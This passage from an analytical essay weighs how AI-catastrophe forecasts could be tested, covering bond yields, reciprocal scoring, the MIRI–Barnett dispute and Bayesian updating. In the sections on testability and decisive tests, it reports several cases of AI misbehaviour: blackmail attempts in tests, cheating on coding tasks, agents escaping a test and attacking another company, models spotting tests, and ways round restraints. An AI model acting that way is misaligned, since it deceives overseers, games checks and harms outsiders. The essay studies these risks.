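Private bets on extinction depend on interest rates, but expectations of extinction could also affect those rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to cause extinction or explosive growth, real interest rates would already be high. People who expect to die soon or become far richer have little reason to save, so fewer would lend and borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

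Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, *g* is expected growth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. An extra 1% annual chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to *ρ* and therefore to *r*.

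At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, they argued, people worried about AI could borrow cheaply and spend the money on safety, or profit by betting that rates would rise.

If a 30-year bond becomes worthless to its owner when the world ends, a probability *P* of that happening before the bond matures adds −ln(1 − *P*)/30 to the yearly rate. A 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 1.6%. A 20% chance adds 0.7 points. FRI's concerned group forecast a 20% chance by 2100, which adds about 0.3 points if the risk is spread evenly over that period. Bond prices were therefore good evidence against confident predictions that the world would end soon, but they gave almost no evidence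 about whether FRI's concerned participants or its skeptics were right.

The same calculation applies to a boom so large that an extra dollar would add almost nothing to people's well-being. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines the good outcome as growth above 30% a year and the bad one as extinction. Expecting either outcome raises interest rates, so a high rate couldn't show which one investors expected.

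The evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found essentially no data on existential risk. They also note that a disaster with survivors could lower interest rates, because people would save as a precaution. Low rates might therefore reflect fear of a terrible AI accident.

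Bond prices probably don't reflect the fear of extinction either. Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Colbourn wanted to borrow, but banks refused him. Chow and colleagues could answer that prices roughly follow the views of the wealthiest investors, so most believers don't need to act. But an investor who bets on higher rates because he expects extinction has to get paid while he can still spend the money. As with extinction shares, he needs other investors to become alarmed well before the end.

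The argument about growth has also drawn objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods worth waiting for, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) models an AI boom in which optimism raises real rates while companies are building, but the economy ends up with more capital and a lower rate than before.

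Real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first made their case. Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. He said this was within historical norms, and he still thought markets weren't predicting transformative AI in the next ten years, or perhaps even 20. The German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives the rate on 23 November as 3.19%, about double its level at the end of 2022.

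If fear of extinction explained the whole increase since 2022, the formula would imply about a 38% chance of doom within 30 years. Attributing all of it to fear would be reckless, because there are more ordinary explanations. An earlier report from the same website, *US-Anleihen: Realrendite springt auf 2,91 Prozent* (2026), attributes a quarter-point jump in the ten-year real rate over four trading days in November to expectations of tighter Federal Reserve policy. Cowen, in *AI could have a surprising effect on interest rates*, predicted in 2024 that spending on chips, data centres and power would push real rates up. Halperin agrees that this demand is probably already having an effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated what AI will do to rates. The low rates of 2022 limited how high a chance of doom investors could have expected, but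 a rate of 3.19% allows for a much higher one.

A more direct approach is to measure how bond yields change when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. It found that long-term US yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

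A simple version of the interest-rate argument predicts the opposite. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average AI model release corresponds to a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, or equally to slightly lower expected growth in consumption. So if investors were thinking about extinction at all, they seem to have become less worried about it after new releases. But yields could also fall without any change in fears of extinction if the gains from AI go to rich people who save more, or if they improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data can't settle which explanation is right.

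Comparing two assets that pay out on the same future date can rule out extinction risk as an explanation for some price changes. Extinction before that date would make both worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. If that ratio moves, something else must have changed.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Organizers can also pay people for forecasts of extinction before anyone knows the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), by Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, proposes asking each forecaster to predict the median forecast of another skilled group and rewarding those who come closest. FRI used this approach in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for questions with deadlines after 2030.

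The method relies on both groups trying to find the truth. If a forecaster has no idea how the other group might go wrong, her best guess about its median is her own best estimate of the answer. Karger and his co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon resolve, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those of people paid under an ordinary proper scoring rule. They also used it to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save. Nobody can observe those answers directly, because a country can't go through the same months twice under different policies.

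One objection is that the method rewards consensus. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance for reasons she thinks the other group will miss, and she expects that group's median forecast to be 1%. She would earn the highest reward by answering 1%. A separate question could record her own 10% estimate, but the reward would not apply to that answer.

Two groups with the same blind spot can also score very well while both are wrong. The superforecasters in FRI's tournament gave a median chance of only 2.3% to the olympiad gold that AI won in 2025. If a second group had given the same median, a forecaster who predicted it perfectly would have earned full marks for a bad estimate. The experiment on short-term questions provides limited reassurance about extinction, because forecasters can answer short-term questions using similar past events and expect the other group to do the same.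 For extinction, they have less evidence and must rely more on guessing what respectable people will say.

### When everyone sees the event

After a disaster smaller than extinction, people would be alive to collect on a bet, but the two sides may still disagree about what happened. In the early 2000s the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017.

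COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties in its first six months. The pandemic was the kind of accident Rees had predicted if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but it doesn't count if the virus spread to people naturally from animals. Although the pandemic was highly visible, the bet came to depend on the virus's origin, which scientists and intelligence agencies have argued about ever since.

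In a case like this, the standard of proof can decide the winner. A rule like FRI's, which requires 80% of a panel to agree that AI caused a disaster, would favour Pinker as long as experts remained divided. A rule that presumed an accident until someone identified the animal source would favour Rees. A bet on an AI disaster could be similarly hard to settle if the disaster destroyed logs that investigators needed, or if a human attacker and an AI system had both contributed to it.

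## Whether near-term results can test a claim about catastrophe

No one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and bettors may disagree about what caused a smaller disaster. Tests of claims about catastrophe therefore have to rely mostly on near-term results. Some critics think near-term results can't test these claims either, because their proponents have never explained how the near term would differ if the claims were true.

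### The charge

Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like today's methods will develop strange goals that nobody chose and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory implies about existing systems, without demanding a dangerous superintelligence as proof. They suspect it implies nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares count a chatbot's bad behaviour as a sign of alien goals, but discount good behaviour because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Their critics' essay compares this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific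 evidence.

Barnett had made a sharper version of the complaint earlier, in response to a MIRI statement about its public messaging. He understood several people there to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a model of AI good enough to justify such confidence about the outcome should also yield new predictions about the years before it. Others have made the same point with the example of an astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth and can also tell people where to look for it next month.

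This version of the argument is about high confidence in extinction. Barnett accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, which takes no special insight to believe. But someone who is 95% sure of extinction is claiming to understand how such systems will behave, and that understanding should also help them forecast what happens before then.

Barnett and colleagues weaken their case that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable by also arguing that the evidence contradicts it. They think the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which they point out rarely happens. They also note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If these are failed predictions, the theory is testable and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues try to cover both possibilities by suggesting that Yudkowsky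 and Soares either reinterpret their old claims or made them too vague to be proved false.

Some people on the other side have become more worried because of recent AI progress. That can be rational only if different events would have made them less worried, so they should be able to describe such events.

Yudkowsky has written that, after learning more about a subject, he realized he should have expected almost any specific fact about it to move his opinion in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* notes that this seems to break a rule he had taught others, that nobody can legitimately expect their confidence to rise on average. His expectation is compatible with the rule if the rare exceptions would move his opinion far enough the other way. For example, someone who is 90% confident in a claim could expect 19 out of 20 possible facts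 to raise her confidence to 91% if the twentieth would lower it to 71% (0.95 × 91 + 0.05 × 71 = 90), but her critics can fairly ask what that twentieth fact would be.

### Whether skeptics are equally untested

One reply is that a theory can be tested only against a rival. MIRI's defenders give the example of a dog in a burning room, where one person predicts that the fire will kill the dog. If another person expects the fire to go out, they can check who is right by watching the flames. But if the other person agrees that the fire will spread and still thinks the dog will be fine, they can't check until they see whether the dog survives.

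An event that is equally likely under two views is not evidence for either over the other. Barnett and Yudkowsky both expect powerful AI, so impressive new models don't support one's view over the other's. To the extent that they expect the same near-term results, those results test neither Barnett's belief that powerful AI will probably be safe nor Yudkowsky's belief that it will be lethal.

Some defenders add that MIRI has already passed one test, because it took human-level AI seriously when most people dismissed the idea. They think it unfair that critics now accept that part of MIRI's view and call the rest unfalsifiable. But many technological optimists also expected human-level AI, so progress towards it supports their views just as much. Critics also point out that Yudkowsky expected a small team to build AI with clever algorithms and gave too little weight to computing power.

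The reply also weakens the case for confidence on either side. If near-term evidence can't favour either side, both must rely on theoretical arguments and on how likely catastrophe seemed to begin with. Barnett thinks the record of past technologies makes that starting probability low, while people at MIRI think that building something smarter than humans makes it high. An honest person could end up almost anywhere in the middle, but it is hard to see how she could get to 95%, or to 0.1%, without evidence that the other side would also recognize.

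The claim that AI will never kill everyone could be proved false tomorrow, but the claim that it will some day can't be proved false by any particular date. A deadline removes much of this difference, because without one a forecaster never has to lower her estimate. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of doom within ten years, spread evenly, and none after that. If five years pass safely, half of that 50% is gone, and her estimate should fall to 25 / (25 + 50), or 33%.

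### Whether the end is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky says endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps in between. That fits his remark to Christiano in 2021 that they would both extrapolate the same trend lines for the next few years. Barnett called the claim about endpoints a cop-out, since forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they go.

Yudkowsky's answer is sometimes right, because an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing or the steps that lead to it. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. An amateur who can't predict a top chess program's moves can be sure it will beat her.

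In both examples, however, the confidence comes from long experience. Physicists have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and chess programs have beaten people many times. Nobody has yet seen what happens after a superintelligence appears. Barnett also objected that the chess comparison assumes, without defending it, that humanity and AI are two players in a game only one can win, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing people rather than just getting more resources.

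A good forecast of an endpoint usually comes with some forecasts of the path. Climate scientists can't predict the weather two months ahead but can say something about the climate in 2100, and their models also give results for 2040 and 2070. A theory of AI doom is about the goals that training produces, so someone who holds it should have expectations about how those goals change as models become more capable, though they don't need to predict next year's benchmark scores or revenue.

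A fair-minded defender of a claim about AI catastrophe might concede that failing to predict the developments leading up to it doesn't support the claim, though it doesn't refute it either.

### Whether the first decisive test would be fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the most important test can happen only once. Before a certain point, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. After it, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

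A commenter who signs as S.K. used this argument in a line-by-line rebuttal of the essay. No known AI model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. We would therefore expect it to behave well today whether or not it would be dangerous later. S.K. also thinks that leading models can probably tell when people are testing them, which would make good behaviour in tests even less informative.

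Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They use Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can resist control in some situations but people can still notice and fix problems.

The break-ins of July 2026 support part of this. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to escape a test and attack another company, but not to do much lasting damage, and OpenAI had a chance to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people will fix the failures they can see, and that a more capable system will learn to avoid noticeable ones. Both sides therefore expect visible misbehaviour to decline as companies work on it. An observer could learn little from a decline without also knowing whether the models had become safer or just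 better at hiding.

If current behaviour is no evidence about later behaviour, that applies to bad behaviour too. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour in support of their theory, including Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Suppose the chance of seeing blackmail in such tests was 30% under their theory and 15% under a rival theory. Seeing it would favour their theory by 2 to 1, and not seeing it would have favoured the rival by 85% to 70%, or about 1.2 to 1. They can count the blackmail as evidence for their theory only if they would have counted its absence as weaker evidence against it.

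Neither side wrote down such numbers in advance, and they interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Barnett and colleagues regard the behaviour on the list as human rather than alien, since people also blackmail and cheat. S.K. replies that few humans share GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. One reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the distinction between human and alien behaviour did not matter, because a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human preferences could also be disastrous. Another argued that many of the risks are matters of logic, and that people dismiss researchers' demonstrations of them as toy examples, even though the demonstrations were only meant to show that the behaviour was possible.

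A logical argument can be a good reason to worry about catastrophe before any evidence arrives. But such an argument usually shows only that a catastrophe could happen. Showing that one is likely requires further premises about training and motives, and experiments can provide evidence about those.

### How far one result should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks two views are equally likely to be right. The chance of catastrophe is 20% under the concerned view and 0.1% under the skeptical view, so her own estimate is the average, about 10%. A near-term question then resolves yes, an outcome that had a probability of 80% under the concerned view and 60% under the skeptical view.

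The likelihood ratio is 80 to 60, or 4 to 3, so her even split becomes 57:43. Her new estimate of catastrophe is:

0.57 × 20% + 0.43 × 0.1% ≈ 11.5%

The two views differ by 20 percentage points on the near-term question, a larger gap than many in the studies above, but a yes raises her estimate by only about one and a half points. A no would have changed her estimate more, because the probability of a no was 40% on the skeptical view and only 20% on the concerned view. She would then be split 33:67, with an estimate of 6.7%.

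To be 90% confident in the concerned view, she would need odds of 9 to 1. Seven yeses in a row would bring the odds to (4/3)⁷, or 7.5 to 1, and eight would bring them to almost exactly 10 to 1, so she would need eight. Even if the concerned view is right about these questions, the chance of eight yeses in a row is only 0.8⁸, or 17%. Each no halves the odds, which cancels more than two yeses. With the mix of yeses and noes that the concerned view predicts, the odds would take about 24 questions to reach 9 to 1 at their average rate of growth, and more if the questions are correlated, as questions about AI usually are.

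The calculation treats the 20% and the 0.1% as fixed, so the observer's estimate must stay between them whatever the near-term results are. Those results could also change what each side thinks, but FRI's participants expected even their best question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. As with the "Cyberattacks" question, the observer also has to assume that the group with the better near-term forecasts is right about catastrophe, and the near-zero correlation in FRI's tournament gave little support for that assumption.

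Her starting point matters too. If she is a skeptic who gives the concerned view only 1% of her trust, the same yes raises her estimate from 0.30% to 0.36%. She has applied the same rule to the same evidence as the undecided observer, but most people would say she hadn't changed her mind.

### How much a skeptic can expect to change her mind

As with the epidemic forecasts, a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities she might hold later. This limits how often she can expect to change her mind. Suppose a skeptic is at 0.1%, and let *a* be the chance that she will later be at 1% or more. Those cases contribute at least *a* × 1% to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. Therefore:

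0.1% ≥ *a* × 1%, so *a* ≤ 10%

If a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, that figure should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Her chance of later reaching 1% is therefore at most 10%, and it is that high only if her estimate would fall to zero in every other case. If it would fall only to 0.05% in those cases, the chance of reaching 1% is at most about 5%.

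The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the general rule that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. FRI's median skeptic gave a probability of 0.12%. By this rule, she should think it at most 0.6% likely that she would ever reach 20%, the typical probability in the concerned group.

When most skeptics barely change their estimates after several years of AI progress, that isn't evidence of stubbornness, because we would see the same thing whether they were stubborn or their estimates were reasonable. A reasonable skeptic should expect beforehand to change her estimate only slightly, but a very surprising event can still change it a lot. An event that is 100 times as probable on the concerned view as on hers would raise her estimate from 0.1% to about 9%. To test whether she is stubborn, a critic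 needs an event that she said in advance would change her estimate, and then has to check whether it does.

People who are nearly certain of doom face the same limit. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 95% gives survival a 5% chance, so she can expect at most a 10% chance of later thinking that survival is as likely as doom.

It is easy to break the rule by accident. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a defence of risk forecasting, Hickman (2024) imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times her current estimate. To be consistent, she would have to either raise her estimate to at most one in 10,000 after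 the attack or start at one in 100,000 or higher.

Carlsmith uses the rule to challenge people who dismiss the risk. If they put the risk at 1% or less, they should be very confident that they will never become seriously worried, and he asks whether they are. Suppose a skeptic admits there is a 30% chance that she would put the risk at 5% after working alongside an AI much smarter than her. She should then put it at 1.5% or more today.

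Carlsmith also thinks it is a warning sign if someone who considers doom unlikely keeps getting more worried. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses the related complaint that people whose estimates keep rising should notice the trend and jump straight to where it leads. But a slow rise can be rational. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI progress will stall for good, which would reduce her estimate to zero. Each year without a stall should then raise her estimate by a ninth. After ten such years it would be 0.29%, having risen every year without her making a mistake. Jumping ahead in the first year would have meant ignoring the chance of a stall.

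### Whether the probabilities mean anything

This arithmetic depends on 20% and 0.1% being meaningful numbers, which some critics deny. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from data on similar drivers. AI extinction has no comparable record, and the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution reveals little about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.
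- **A theory.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and politics.
- **The forecaster's record.** People can trust a forecaster who has often been right, but only on questions similar to the ones she got right.

They also argue that a forecaster can have a good record and still overestimate the probability of rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never answers below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

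The problem is less severe than those numbers suggest. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. If organizers asked only about such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, she is probably exaggerating the risk, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if her estimates were right. The harder problem is that a forecaster who is good at judging rare earthquakes and coups may be bad at judging AI.

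Cosmos Institute focuses on the missing link between near-term findings and estimates of the probability of extinction. Early in the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists used data on hospital admissions to estimate how many infected people would die, and deaths soon showed whether they were right. Researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people in a laboratory, but they have no tested model for turning that rate into a probability of extinction. Cosmos Institute also asks what could show that a 30% estimate of doom was wrong, since it is compatible with both survival and extinction. A single 30% forecast of a ceasefire has the same problem, but that forecaster will have made hundreds of similar forecasts that people can check together.

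*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explains why the missing model is so hard to build. The paper considers the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but works out what a formal model would need in order to test one common argument for it.

Their analogy is a rocket aimed at the Moon. If someone argues that it will miss because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't test the argument, however accurate it is in other ways. To test the argument about AI, a model needs at least these features:

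1. Human concerns such as happiness and harm can't be basic building blocks. A game in which the AI chooses between buttons labelled "help" and "harm" fails.
2. The AI can change or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
3. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
4. The AI has some way around the restrictions on it, such as manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with its restraints, or using effects that its designers didn't know about.

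Each feature makes the model more complicated, and a model with all four may be too complicated for anyone to analyse rigorously. Experimenting with increasingly powerful AI instead would create the danger that the experiments were meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk could be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not it is real. They do not rule out splitting the problem into parts simple enough to study.

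This helps explain why people who predict an AI catastrophe can offer so few tests. It undermines confident claims that AI is safe as much as confident claims that it is dangerous. If a model behaves well in a simplified environment, that may only be because the environment left out whatever makes AI dangerous.

### What users of the probabilities reply

Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote her reply, points out that people who reject probabilities make the same judgments in words. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will disagree about how small "negligible" is. Hickman's own cyberattack example contains an inconsistency that a reader can find only because she wrote down numbers, which supports her point.

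She also values forecasts for how they change over time. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast was 45% on 28 January and rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, newspapers ran confident articles saying that it wouldn't happen. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, where troop movements and previous invasions provide evidence, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, where the probability may rise only because forecasters have become more anxious.

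A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as the two of them claim. They place the burden of proof on people who want governments to limit others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate than high ones.

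*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* notes that policymakers may respond to a forecast in ways that make it less likely to come true. If governments act on a warning of a 20% chance of catastrophe and none occurs, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have led them to prevent the catastrophe. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by giving a probability that assumes policy stays the same. That assumption is hard to define for AI, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor observed, because companies make their systems more controllable for ordinary commercial reasons.

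The critics are most convincing about calculations that multiply a shaky probability by the value of all future lives. A forecaster who can't tell 1% from 0.01% can use such a calculation to justify any policy she likes. But the critics' alternatives need rough probabilities too. Cosmos Institute suggests funding a range of approaches, starting with cheap and reversible measures, and committing more money as observable milestones are reached. Funders would still have to decide how much to spend on AI rather than on pandemics, and which milestones matter.

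Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can check them and forecasters can build a track record. But they warn that the questions are often much narrower than their titles suggest. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the rules defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

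### Questions that would separate the two sides better

A result tells an observer more when the two sides assign it very different probabilities. Suppose the probability of a yes is 80% on the concerned view and 10% on the skeptical view. If she starts evenly split between the views, a single yes moves her to 89:11 in favor of the concerned view, almost as far as eight results of the earlier kind, and raises her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to about 18%. A no moves her to 18:82 and lowers her estimate to about 4%.

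Questions about the speed of AI progress can't test a claim about catastrophe when both sides expect fast progress. People like Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about what goals capable AI will have, whether people can control it, and how much damage it will do if they can't.

Cosmos Institute lists several conjectures about AI motives that researchers can already try to refute, including that particular kinds of training produce deception, that models above some level of ability resist correction, and that misbehaviour learned in one area spreads to others. But a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers could partly address this by secretly training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking another team to find it. If such teams usually succeed, they could examine ordinary models in the same way, and forecasters could predict how often they will find a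 serious goal that the developer didn't intend. The question should be whether the goal conflicts with what people want, because calling an AI's drives "alien" or "human" doesn't settle whether they are dangerous.

Tests of safeguards could imitate the problem of having only one try. A company would develop a safeguard on its current models, then apply it unchanged to the next, much more capable generation in a sealed environment. Outside testers would measure how often it failed the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safer by fixing problems in successive versions, so they should expect few serious failures, and fewer with each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect safeguards to break as the gap in ability grows. The usual practice of patching a safeguard before measuring it would hide this difference.

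The third useful kind of evidence is how harm grows with ability. The novice laboratory trial was a test of this. For AI agents, investigators could record the cost of each break-in and the ability of the model responsible. Costs rising much faster than ability would support the concerned view, while defences keeping up would support the skeptics. The record would need disclosure rules, because if companies hid expensive incidents, costs would appear to rise more slowly than they really do.

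Each side would have to give its probabilities before the results came in, and say what it expected if companies responded to bad news by changing their methods. Even then, the tests would involve only models too weak to take over. Suppose a frozen safeguard holds through several generations of models, and that someone with Yudkowsky's view had given this a 40% chance while a skeptic had given it 90%. The evenly split observer would lower her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to about 6%. If the person with Yudkowsky's view had also said 90%, because he expected trouble only from a system that could take over, her estimate would stay at 10%.
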